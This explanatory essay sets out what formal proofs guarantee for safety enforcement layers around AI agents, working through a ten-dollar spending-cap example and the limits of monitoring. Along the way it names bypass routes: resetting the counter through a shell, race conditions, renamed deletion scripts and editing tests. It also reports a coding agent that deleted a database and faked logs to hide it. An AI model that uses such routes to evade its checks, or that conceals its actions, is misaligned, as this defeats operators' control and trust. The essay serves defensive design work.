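# What formal guarantees establish for safety enforcement layers around AI agents when the implementation is assumed correct

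## Enforcement layers and the form of their guarantees

An enforcement layer is ordinary software that receives each action an AI agent proposes and allows, changes or refuses it before it takes effect. The rule it applies, called its policy, may be a spending limit, a list of permitted tools, or a ban on sending confidential files outside a company. Some developers also publish theorems about their layers, typically that no sequence of proposed actions can take spending past the limit. These theorems hold if the code behaves as the proof describes, the agent has no other way to act, and outside services behave as expected, so the value of each theorem depends on its assumptions.

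### The agent and the layer

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with tools. A program sends the model a task and a description of the tools. The model returns text, which may include a request in a fixed format, such as a call to an email tool with an address and a message. The program parses the request, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no request, or when something else stops it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from its set of tools.

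The model produces only text, and the surrounding program turns that text into effects on things like mailboxes and databases. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness, meaning all the non-model infrastructure that connects a model to the world while it runs. The enforcement layer is the part of the harness that a proposed action must pass through to reach a tool. The older name for such a component in computer security is a reference monitor.

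The model runs on the machines of a provider, usually a separate company, which bills for input and output text by the token (a word or fragment of a word). The agent's requests therefore come from the provider's machines. Most enforcement layers sit between the model's output and the tools. Others also sit in front of the call to the model, because that call costs money too.

A developer could write a safety rule into the model's instructions, but the model would process it as more text, and text in an email or on a web page can pull the output in another direction. Ng and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A check in a separate layer of code works the same way whatever text the model produces. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) reports a broad consensus that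 a model should not authorize its own actions.

### A ten-dollar example

Spending limits make a good test case, since they are simple to state and agents do overrun them. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents of this kind from public issue trackers. Suppose, then, that an operator gives an agent a budget B of $10 and three tools. One searches the web, one sends email, and one summarises a document by means of a paid call to a second language model. The operator declares a fixed cost for each. The whole layer fits in eight lines, with amounts in cents:

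```
1  B = 1000; spent = 0
2  permitted = {search, send_email, summarise}
3  cost = {search: 100, send_email: 100, summarise: 300}
4  on proposal (tool, arguments):
5      with lock:
6          if tool not in permitted or spent + cost[tool] > B: return refusal
7          spent = spent + cost[tool]
8      return run(tool, arguments)
```

If an agent requests three summaries, the layer allows them and the counter reaches $9. A fourth would bring it to $12, so line 6 refuses it. A $1 search is still allowed and brings the counter to exactly $10, after which the layer refuses every request. Line 6 refuses a request for a tool called `delete_files` however much money remains.

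The lock in line 5 lets only one proposal at a time through lines 6 and 7. Without it, two proposals for summaries could arrive together when the counter stands at $7. Both would read 700, pass the test, and write 1000 to `spent`. The layer would then have let through $13 of calls while its counter showed $10.

The $3 for a summary is the operator's figure, but the provider's bill for the second model will vary with the document's length. The $10 does not cover the loop's calls to the agent's own model, because those calls do not pass through these lines.

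### States, steps and the policy

To prove anything about the eight lines, one first replaces them with a mathematical description. The usual choice is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a rule for which steps an action can cause. Here the state is a single number u, the amount in `spent`, and it starts at 0. An action is a pair (t, x) of a tool name and arguments. Write P for the set of permitted tools and c(t) for the declared cost of tool t. There are two kinds of step:

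```
run:     u  becomes  u + c(t),  and the layer runs t on x,    if t is in P and u + c(t) ≤ B
refuse:  u  stays    u,         and nothing runs,             otherwise
```

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) sets up its proof in the same way, but also attaches to each step a "boundary event" that records what crossed from the layer into the world. A refusal counts as an event with no effect, so every proposed action, however unusual, leads to some step in every state.

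A policy is then a condition that either holds or fails for each step, given the state before, the action, the event and the state after. The policy in the example has two clauses.

1. No tool outside P ever runs.
2. The declared costs of all the calls that the layer lets through never add up to more than B.

One can check the first clause on each step alone. The second concerns the whole history, but the state carries a running total, so one can check it on each step too. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. A budget avoids that limit only because one number summarises everything about the past that the policy depends on, and few policies can be summarised this way.

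The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is u ≤ B. It holds at the start because u = 0 and B = 1000. A run step occurs only if u + c(t) ≤ B, so the invariant still holds afterwards, and a refusal does not change u. By induction, u ≤ B holds after any number of steps.

But u ≤ B only describes a number in memory, and it held even in the mishap with the missing lock, when the counter showed $10 although $13 worth of calls had gone out. Proving the policy also requires a second invariant, that u equals the total declared cost of the calls let through so far. Both sides are 0 at the start, and each run step adds c(t) to both. Together, the two invariants imply the second clause of the policy. The second invariant failed in the mishap. The transition system takes one proposal at a time, and the code does so only because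 of the lock.

Neither invariant mentions a real bill. Every amount in the proof is a declared one.

The trusted base is everything that must work for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. In the example, it includes the interpreter that executes the eight lines, the library that supplies the lock, and `run`, which must execute the named tool on the given arguments and do nothing else. It also includes the memory that holds `spent`, which only line 7 may write to once the agent has started. A component is called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on it, whether or not anyone has found it reliable.

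The language model is not in the trusted base, which is the main attraction of the approach. Moon and Varshney also exclude the prompts, the training process and whatever strategy selects the actions. Their proof assumes the model can produce arbitrary actions, so it does not depend on how the model behaves.

### The general form

The guarantee for the example, and the others of its kind, have this form:

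> For every sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, … the agent may propose, if assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ hold, then every step satisfies the policy.

The opening words cover a competent agent, a confused one, and one that follows an attacker's instructions. The statement is not probabilistic and does not rest on a sample of test cases. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and the proof can conclude that the policy will hold without studying the model further.

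"Every sequence" can include sequences that make the theorem's assumptions false. Suppose the operator adds a fourth tool that runs shell commands. The agent may now propose a sequence that finds the layer's process and resets `spent` to zero. The theorem remains true of that sequence, but only because the sequence makes an assumption false, and a conditional with a false "if" is automatically true. "Whatever the agent does" therefore has to mean whatever it proposes while the assumptions hold. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) includes this restriction in its threat model, under which the agent may call the layer but may not change the policy, and the operator must protect the layer from modification.

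If the proof is sound and the policy has failed, at least one assumption was false, so an investigator can start by checking the listed assumptions. The policy can still hold when an assumption is false. For example, the lock could be broken for months without harm if no two proposals arrived together during that time.

That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, and research papers tend to do so. Khan proves that a spending cap holds under five named assumptions, four of which concern the provider's billing and prices. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), the proof of the first theorem cites four numbered assumptions, the first of which is that no path bypasses the layer. The assumptions differ between systems, but for a layer like the one in the example they fall into five kinds.

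- Code: the running program behaves as the transition system describes. In the example, the lock really excludes a second proposal, and the addition in line 7 is exact.
- Mediation: every effect the agent can cause passes through the layer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states this as a property of every reachable state, in none of which may a tool call go ahead without passing an enforcement point.
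- Tools and providers: outside services do what the layer's description of them implies. A search tool searches, and does not also post the query to a public forum.
- Cost figures: the declared costs are at least as high as the real ones. If a summary costs $5 and the table has $3, three summaries come to $15 within a budget of $10.
- Behaviour on failure: when a component breaks or restarts, the system does not drop the check or lose the record. If the example's process crashes and starts again, line 1 sets `spent` back to 0 and the agent has a fresh $10.

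A further failure, separate from the five, is that the policy may not express what the operator wanted. The example policy permits email but doesn't restrict recipients, so an agent could send a customer list to ten strangers for $10 without breaking any rule. Moon and Varshney count this as a separate source of failure in deployed systems. No proof can detect it, because the proof starts from the policy as written.

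### Who publishes such guarantees

Small open-source libraries make some of the boldest claims. ClampAI, a Python library, lists eight guarantees and labels six of them "proven", including one that spending never exceeds the budget. VERONICA-Core, also in Python, advertises a hard cost ceiling that it applies before sending a call to the model, and its developers cite tests and security audits in support. These are the projects' own descriptions, not evidence that the software works.

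The research systems of 2026 make narrower claims and state them in more detail. Shivakumar and colleagues built Agenra, a policy language whose central checks run as code with proofs in Lean, a proof checker. Moon and Varshney verified the main loop of PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Khan's Token Budgets is a Rust library that relies on the Rust compiler to reject programs that would spend the same budget twice. All three papers state what they leave unproven. For example, Agenra's proofs cover the Lean core, but the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools remains in the trusted base.

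## What it means to assume that the implementation is correct

The assumption that "the implementation is correct" doesn't specify what the code has to be correct about. The theorem about the ten-dollar budget is empty on one reading of this assumption and has real content on others, though less than a reader might expect from the word "proven".

### Three readings of the assumption

For the eight lines of the example, the short form could mean any of the following.

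- Policy reading: the code satisfies both clauses of the policy.
- Model reading: the code behaves, step for step, as the transition system describes.
- Platform reading: the language, the libraries and the machine behave as documented. The lock excludes a second proposal, and memory keeps what the program wrote there.

The platform reading assumes nothing about the programmer. A flawless interpreter will execute a mistaken line exactly as it stands.

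A behaviour is a complete record of what the agent proposed and what the layer did. Deployed is the set of behaviours that the running layer can produce, and Source is the set that the program text would produce on a machine that worked as documented. Model is the set that the transition system permits, and Policy is the set in which no step breaks the policy. "X ⊆ Y" means that everything in X is also in Y. The goal is always to show that Deployed ⊆ Policy.

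| Reading | What it assumes | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Deployed ⊆ Policy | nothing |
| Model | Deployed ⊆ Model | Model ⊆ Policy |
| Platform | Deployed ⊆ Source | Source ⊆ Policy |

The induction on the ten-dollar example proved Model ⊆ Policy. Proving Source ⊆ Policy takes more work because the proof has to cover the actual code, either directly or through a refinement proof that connects the code to the model.

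Moon and Varshney's theorem fits the model reading. They state that it holds for a state machine, not for the running Python, and that the state machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware. Khan's compile-time check against double spending fits the platform reading because it depends on a working Rust compiler. Khan only conjectures that the compiled program respects the spending cap, because a compiler bug or the scheduler could break the cap even if the source passes every check.

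### The circularity objection

A sceptic could argue against the whole enterprise like this:

1. The theorem states that if the implementation is correct, no sequence of proposed actions breaks the policy.
2. An implementation is correct if it does what it is for.
3. An enforcement layer is for preventing any sequence of proposed actions from breaking the policy.
4. So the theorem states that if no sequence breaks the policy, then no sequence breaks the policy.
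5. That is true of every layer, including one that allows everything.
6. So the theorem gives no reason to trust this layer more than any other.

Anyone who holds the policy reading has to accept this argument. The way to avoid its conclusion is to reject premise 2. In a useful theorem, "correct" means that the code matches a description of how the layer works, and code can match it exactly and still overspend.

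The theorem then states that, for any set Deployed, if Deployed ⊆ Model then Deployed ⊆ Policy. This is equivalent to Model ⊆ Policy, which is a claim about the design and contains no information about the code. If the model permits even one behaviour that overspends, the theorem is false, because a program that does exactly what the model permits satisfies the assumption and can still overspend. If the model permits no such behaviour, every program that does only what the model permits is safe.

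This reply works only if the description is independent of the policy. If a project describes its layer only as "a component that keeps spending under the limit", Model and Policy are the same set and the theorem is empty again. The description has to specify what the layer compares, stores, and runs at each step.

A theorem can also be empty because someone copied the policy from the code. Moon and Varshney had to guard against this because they use language models to write their specifications. The step in their pipeline that derives the safety property has no access to the code, so it cannot redescribe what the code does. They also check that the proof fails when they strip down the invariant and, in a separate test, when they insert a plausible modelling error.

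These checks did not catch everything. Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline with the code visible, on a program that did not fit the template for the property. The language model's specification never wrote to one of the template's fields, so the record stayed empty, the property held in every reachable state, and the specification passed all the checks. The ten-dollar layer could have the same defect. If it never records a recipient, the rule "every recorded recipient is a customer" always holds.

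### A design error and a typing error

Suppose that searches sometimes time out, and the designer decides that the layer should retry a failed call up to three times. The rule for a run step becomes:

```
run:  u  becomes  u + c(t),  and the layer runs t on x up to 4 times,
      stopping at the first success,    if t is in P and u + c(t) ≤ B
```

The agent requests ten searches at $1 each. All ten pass the check, and the counter ends at $10. But if every search needs all three retries, the layer makes forty calls with a total declared cost of $40. Assuming that the implementation is correct does not prevent this, because a correct implementation makes all forty calls.

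Anyone who tries to prove that this design satisfies the policy will find the problem. The invariant u ≤ B still holds, but the invariant that u equals the total declared cost of the calls let through fails at the first retry. A step with four attempts adds c(t) to u and 4c(t) to the total. No proof of the policy exists, because the design permits behaviours that break it. The designer could charge for each attempt separately, or charge for four attempts in advance, in which case $10 would cover only two searches. Khan describes how, in practice, a retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before an operator notices.

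Now go back to the original design, without retries, and suppose that the programmer types a minus sign for a plus in line 6:

```
6          if tool not in permitted or spent - cost[tool] > B: return refusal
```

This layer allows five summaries, which cost $15. The proof about the transition system is still valid, since the transition system has not changed. But the theorem assumed that Deployed ⊆ Model, which is now false.

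A theorem under the model reading can exclude the retry error but not the typing error. A theorem under the platform reading would exclude both, because its proof would have to cover line 6 and would fail there.

Whether a mistake counts as a design error depends on how much the description covers. If the description omits retries and a programmer adds the loop inside `run`, the same forty calls result from an implementation error. The missing lock is also an implementation error if the model takes one proposal at a time, because such a model cannot represent two proposals reading the counter together. In a finer model, with separate steps for reading and writing the counter, the race would be a design error. Adding detail to the model lets the proof cover more mistakes but makes the proof longer.

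Khan tested the effect of a mistake of this kind by having a parent agent split a budget among several others that run at the same time. A Python version without proper locking overspent in 30 of 30 runs, while three more careful versions, one of them a Python counter with a lock, never overspent. The Rust compiler rejects the faulty version. Khan designed the test to isolate this race condition, so the result does not show how often programmers make the mistake. However, he found the same race condition in 11 of his catalogued incidents.

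### Validity and soundness

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. The argument for a deployed layer has two premises: everything the model permits satisfies the policy, and the running code does only what the model permits. It follows that the running code satisfies the policy. A proof can establish the first premise, but the second needs other support, such as tests.

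The minus sign in line 6 makes both the premise about the running code and the conclusion false. If the programmer had instead typed `<` in place of `>`, the layer would refuse every call, and the policy would hold even though the code still didn't match the model. When the premise about the code is false, nobody can infer anything about the deployed system from the theorem.

### The dispute over program verification

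In the late 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued, often rudely, about whether anyone can prove that running code is correct. Their target was a claim by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, that one can deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it in any given environment. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a University at Buffalo bibliography of the dispute, also quotes a more careful sentence in which Hoare makes the guarantee conditional. Once the program, the compiler and the hardware are all known to be correct, he wrote, one can predict results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

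De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made a sociological argument against program verification in 1979. They argued that mathematicians believe a proof after other mathematicians have read it and looked for mistakes, and that nobody wants to read long, boring proofs about programs. A developer of statistical software agreed in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He could not recall any case in which a proof would have been useful, and he divided software errors into implementation bugs and specification errors. The minus sign is plainly an implementation bug, but the retry rule is closer to a specification error, and attempting a proof would have exposed it.

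Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, made the more basic objection that a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can know how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He accepted that one can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure, but concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

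Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. They also pointed to existing proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had held the view he attacked, and that running compilers and hardware are physical systems too. He was right about the second point, because a proof about a compiler removes one assumption but itself depends on assumptions about the machine underneath.

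In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Barwise (1989) argued that both camps tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about a model applies to the real world to the extent that the model fits it, and that fit usually can't be proved mathematically. Barwise did not share Fetzer's pessimism, because the same is true of all applied mathematics, and models of computers are better than most.

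The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to correct Barwise's article, which had dropped the words "in any given environment" from a quotation of Hoare. Barwise replied that the restored words could mean either the physical surroundings of the computer or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer's objection succeeds if Hoare meant the physical surroundings, but if he meant a model, the proofs are possible and their usefulness depends on how accurate the model is.

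Barwise was more worried about the world around the computer, especially its users, which is far harder to model. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, used a program that controls landings at an airport to separate two kinds of specification. One kind relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for example that it clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets such a specification is a purely mathematical question. An example of the other kind is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors working, pilots obeying and all aircraft using the system. For the ten-dollar layer, the first kind of specification is that declared costs stay within $10, and the second is that the operator's bill stays within $10. Tool calls that bypass the layer correspond to aircraft that do not use the landing system.

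McCarthy accepted that a verified program can still fail because of a fault in the machine, its manual, the compiler, the proof checker or the specification, but he also described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test programs on cases. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. McCarthy's stated goal comes close to that view, so Fetzer's target was not entirely a straw man. Paulson reports that even seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still needs tests, some of them for code that the proof assumes is correct.

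The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. In a later newsgroup post, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and Barwise and McCarthy described it the same way. Both sides could therefore accept a proof of Model ⊆ Policy and agree that Deployed ⊆ Model is an empirical matter. The label "proven" on a guarantee in a library such as ClampAI can apply at most to a description of the library or to its source text.

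A more capable AI agent may be better at finding places where an enforcement layer's code does not match its specification, a difficulty that was marginal in 1989. This is so even though, as Moon and Varshney argue, the match itself does not weaken as AI models become more capable. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. An ordinary driver would probably never encounter that condition, but an agent that keeps trying different actions after each refusal is in effect searching for conditions under which the enforcement layer fails.

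## Which properties can hold whatever the agent does

Even a layer whose code matches its formal model exactly can enforce only some policies. It can enforce the ten-dollar cap by refusing actions, but it cannot guarantee that the agent finishes the task, because it has no way to make the agent propose a good action. By 2005, computer scientists had worked out much of the boundary between enforceable and unenforceable policies for ordinary programs.

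### Safety and liveness

A run is a sequence of actions, either finite or endless. A property sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Write P(σ) for "run σ is acceptable". Two kinds of property matter here:

```
safety:    every σ with P(σ) false has a finite beginning σ′ such that
           P(τ) is false for every run τ that starts with σ′
liveness:  every finite σ is the beginning of some run τ with P(τ) true
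```

A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, where "bad" means something that no later action can repair. For example, a run breaks the ten-dollar cap at the call that raises the declared total from $9 to $12, and nothing the agent does afterwards brings the total down. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "The agent replies to the customer" is a liveness property because, however long the agent has delayed, it could still reply at the next step. Many ordinary requirements, such as "book the flight without overspending", combine the two.

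### Stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that follow the steps of a single run and stop the program when its next step would break the policy. He proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, because any policy they enforce has to meet three conditions.

1. The monitor has only the current run to go on, so each run must satisfy or break the policy by itself, without comparison with other runs.
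2. The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It must therefore prevent an unacceptable beginning even if later steps would have made up for it. So in an enforceable policy, later steps never make up for it.
3. The monitor has to reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps, so every such run must have an unacceptable finite beginning.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Schneider's monitors end the run when an action would violate the policy, whereas an enforcement layer usually refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Schneider also considered refusing the action, and found that adding this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

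One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The ten-dollar layer could enforce this with one more variable, `has_read`, which starts as false and becomes true at the first file read. Once it is true, the layer refuses every email.

A rule about information is harder to enforce. Suppose the operator wants nothing in a confidential report to reach outsiders. The agent reads the report and writes to a client, "Let's meet on Monday". If it would have written "Tuesday" had the report shown a loss, a client who knows the code can infer that the report didn't show one. Detecting this leak requires comparing the run with one that never happened. The policy therefore fails the first condition, and no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce it exactly. A monitor can enforce a stricter policy, such as no email after a file read, but it then also blocks emails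 that reveal nothing.

The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "No user waits more than 60 seconds for a file" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. A monitor can enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because stopping the program stops the count. In the same sense, a layer can enforce "the agent finishes within 50 steps" by halting every unfinished run after step 49, although this leaves the tasks in those runs incomplete.

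### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton. It can suppress an action, so that the action has no outside effect, and insert an action that the program did not request. By combining the two, it can let the program proceed as if its actions had taken effect, then perform them once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions similarly.

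Edit automata can also enforce some policies that are not safety properties. One example is the policy that a run which does anything must eventually perform an audit. A run that has acted but not yet performed an audit violates this policy, but an audit at the next step would repair it, so the policy is not a safety property. An edit automaton enforces it by holding back every action until the program requests the audit, then releasing them all. If the program never requests the audit, no action takes effect, and an empty run satisfies the policy. The monitor therefore enforces the policy without guaranteeing that an audit happens.

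Ligatti and his co-authors proved that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal" property for which the empty run is acceptable and a program can decide which finite runs are acceptable. Under such a property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. The class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. It excludes "the program eventually closes every file it opens", because a program can keep opening a new file before closing the previous one. Each file is eventually closed, but after the first step at least one file is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the sequence.

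The extra power is smaller than it looks for AI agents, because a model often needs the result of one action to choose the next. A layer can hold back ten draft emails, or a batch of database changes, until a check on the whole batch succeeds. But it can't do this with an email whose reply the program needs, an example given by Ligatti and colleagues, because no reply will come until the email is sent. The search and summary calls in the ten-dollar example can't be held back either, since neither returns anything useful until it runs.

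### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

These results concern what a monitor can do to a run, whatever program produces it. To apply them to a language model, Moon and Varshney use havoc semantics, a standard technique from program verification. They represent the model in Dafny as a procedure with a declared return type and no body. Because the proof checker has no code to inspect, it treats every value of that type as a possible result, and the proof must hold for all of them.

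It is easy to see why this covers every model. Think of an agent as a function f that takes the history so far and returns the next action:

```
aᵢ = f(everything that happened before step i)
```

The proof holds for any f because it covers every sequence of actions that running f against the layer could produce. If the model picks its words at random, each outcome of the random choices fixes one function f, which the proof also covers. The proof therefore still holds if a weak model is replaced with a much stronger one, one with hostile aims, or one that has read the layer's source code. The theorem does assume that the model's output reaches the layer as an action of the declared type, so Moon and Varshney trust the parser that turns text into actions.

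Guarantees that hold whatever the agent does are less precise, because their proofs may not use any fact about what models tend to do. Suppose the operator's policy is that the agent emails only people who are relevant to the task, and the model in use follows it 999 times out of 1,000. Under havoc semantics, the proof can't use that record. The layer has to determine relevance itself from the address and its own records, or the operator has to use a fixed list of addresses. The list will stop a hostile agent from emailing anyone else, but it will also stop a helpful agent from answering a new customer.

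Havoc semantics also makes it impossible to prove any liveness property that depends on the agent's proposals. An arbitrary source of actions might propose forbidden actions forever, or send the same search a thousand times. A theorem that covers every model has to cover models that behave this way, so it can't imply that the agent gets anything done.

### Sorting some policies

Moon and Varshney's policies, like the ten-dollar one, are conditions on single steps. That restriction and Schneider's theorem give two tests for a proposed policy: a violation must occur at a definite step, and the layer must be able to recognise that step from the action and its own records before the action takes effect.

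| Policy | Does a violation show at a definite step? | Can the layer recognise it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared costs stay within $10 | Yes | Yes |
| Only tools on the list run | Yes | Yes |
| Never send the raw report | Yes, if "raw" means the exact text | For copies that it can match |
| The task is finished | No | There is no such step |
| The answer is true | Yes, when the agent gives the answer | Rarely |
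| No harm results from a permitted shell command | Sometimes, possibly much later | No |

The layer can enforce the rule about the raw report if the rule covers only the report's exact text. It can keep a copy and refuse any message that contains that text, but a translation or a different encoding would get through. The operator probably cares about the information in the report, which raises the same problem as the Monday email.

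A layer can refuse to let a coding agent mark a job as done until a set of tests passes. The rule it enforces, "never mark a job as done while a test fails", is a safety property. It doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task, because the agent might still work for a week without passing the tests.

A layer also cannot guarantee that every answer is true, but for a different reason. This is formally a safety property, because a false answer is a bad event at a definite moment and no later correction can undo it. However, the text of an answer and the layer's records seldom show whether the answer is true. A layer could check a departure time in a reply against the airline's database, which would make that time as reliable as the database. It has nothing against which to check a claim about why the customer's last flight was late. Moon and Varshney say their method does not cover truthfulness,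 deception or manipulation.

### Why a shell empties the guarantee

A shell runs whatever command it receives, and an `eval` action does the same for program code. Suppose the operator adds `shell` to the list of permitted tools at a declared cost of zero, and suppose also that no command can touch the layer. The theorem from the ten-dollar example still holds, so no tool outside the list runs and declared costs stay within $10. But a single command can delete every file, post the customer list on a website and call a paid model a thousand times. The layer receives all of this as one permitted action with text as its argument. Moon and Varshney write that such an action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", so the agent can do whatever the shell can do.

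An enforcement layer can't reliably block harmful commands by inspecting their text. If it refuses commands that contain `rm`, which deletes files, the agent can write a script that deletes them and run it under a harmless name. No program can determine what every possible command will do. A list of permitted commands is better, provided that it doesn't include a general interpreter such as `python`, which would let the agent run any script it writes.

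The better remedy is to offer narrow actions. The interface in Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proof has only four kinds of action, and the policy permits file reads only inside one workspace folder. Some actions allow more than their names suggest. If the agent can edit the tests, for example, "run the test suite" lets it execute arbitrary code, just as `eval` would.

An operator who needs a shell can put a second monitor underneath it. Schneider's steps can be any size, down to a single memory access, so an operating system sandbox can check each file access and network connection a command makes. At that level the operator can forbid all network connections, but can hardly express a rule like "email only existing customers", because an email is just a series of bytes on a connection. Moon and Varshney recommend both a verified layer and a sandbox.

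### Complete mediation

Everything so far rests on the assumption of complete mediation, which one can state exactly as follows:

> In every run, the agent causes effects only through actions that the layer has already checked and allowed with the same arguments.

The requirement goes back to 1972, when a computer security panel for the US Air Force described the reference monitor. This mechanism checks each reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. The panel wanted it to be tamper-proof, always in use (complete mediation), and small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel added that any program exempted from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.

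That rule disqualified a commercial operating system of the time. Most of it ran with the memory checks switched off, so it had to count as part of the monitor. The system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Likewise, a logging component or plug-in in an agent's harness belongs to the trusted base if it can reach the network without passing through the layer and the agent can influence what it sends.

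In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed complete mediation among eight design principles, and the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* describes it as the core of access control today. Moon and Varshney's version, "effect exclusivity", also requires the mathematical model to contain an event for each effect. They list what could break it, including direct calls from Python code and network or file access that the agent's process happens to have.

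Finding all the paths is difficult. Schneider pointed out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, and some of those may be deep inside the system. A web search, for example, counts as sending because the query leaves the company. Developers do get this wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

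A shell tool can meet the definition of complete mediation because the enforcement layer checks every command. Mediation ensures that the layer receives each action, but how useful that is depends on how much a single action can do.

### What refusals do to the task

Completing a task safely requires both a safety property and a liveness property, and an enforcement layer can guarantee only the safety property. On one benchmark, a safety check intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues treats this gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely as its most important finding about enforcement.

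The figures come from a single study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop under written rules and is scored on the final state of a database. Across 2,970 runs, the study compared a plain agent with two designs that check each action and send rejected ones back for revision. Agents rarely recovered from a rejection. After one, the larger model completed the task in 21% of runs on the simpler tasks, and the rate was close to zero on complex shop tasks. Checking also increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

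This is weak evidence about enforcement layers in the sense used here. The checker was a language model, and after three attempts in one turn the system accepted the last proposal by default. Some of the missing safe completions are therefore violations that got through rather than tasks that a refusal stopped. Most violations in the high-performing agents involved invented customer identifiers, which ordinary code could have checked against the database. Sah and colleagues also report the 94% once as a share of actions and once as a share of runs, which are different quantities. Both models were small, so stronger agents may recover more often. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

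Checks written as ordinary code worked better in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026). The study used the airline tasks from a later version of the benchmark, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even ones that the airline's rules forbid. With a cheap model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. Four checks that compared each proposed change with the current bookings raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

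Refusals can raise the success rate because some mistakes can't be undone. If the agent cancels a booking it should have kept, the task fails, so refusing the cancellation keeps success possible. On the 26 tasks where a check refused something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, but about two thirds of those runs still failed. In a shop setting, where the tools already rejected forbidden requests, the checks added little.

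The four checks also differed widely in how well they worked. The one that blocks ineligible cancellations was right all 161 times it fired and accounted for nearly all of the gain. Another was right only 5% of the time, so it represented the airline's rule poorly, however faithfully the code implemented the check. Reddy and colleagues found a similar overall gain, from 61.2% to 71.6%, with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, but they used few runs and did not repeat the experiment.

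What happens after a refusal depends on the model, which havoc semantics leaves out. Dantas and colleagues suggest that models recover badly partly because a conversation containing a refusal may look unlike anything in the training data. The model would then make more mistakes, which lead to still less familiar situations. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the number of errors over T steps could be proportional to T²ε, compared with Tε in familiar situations. They offer this as a hypothesis, and no study in their survey tested it.

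A layer can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. The survey describes a system, Agent-C, that does this as the model generates the action, and this raised task performance in the system's own evaluation. Agent-C puts into practice the edit automaton's ability to insert actions, and its approach depends on a permitted action that serves the same purpose.

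## Arguments from code paths

A code-path argument shows that every path execution can take through the program text preserves the invariant. The first proof about the ten-dollar layer was instead about a transition system, and it relied on the assumption that the eight lines of code match that system. In the earlier notation, a code-path argument proves Source ⊆ Policy, under the platform reading of correctness. ClampAI's developer means this kind of argument when he labels a guarantee "proven".

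### The proof for the eight lines

The part of the layer that handles a proposal is short:

```
4  on proposal (tool, arguments):
5      with lock:
6          if tool not in permitted or spent + cost[tool] > B: return refusal
7          spent = spent + cost[tool]
8      return run(tool, arguments)
```

Let `started` be the total declared cost of all the calls that line 8 has begun. The program doesn't store this number, which exists only for the proof. The invariant is:

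```
started ≤ spent ≤ B
```

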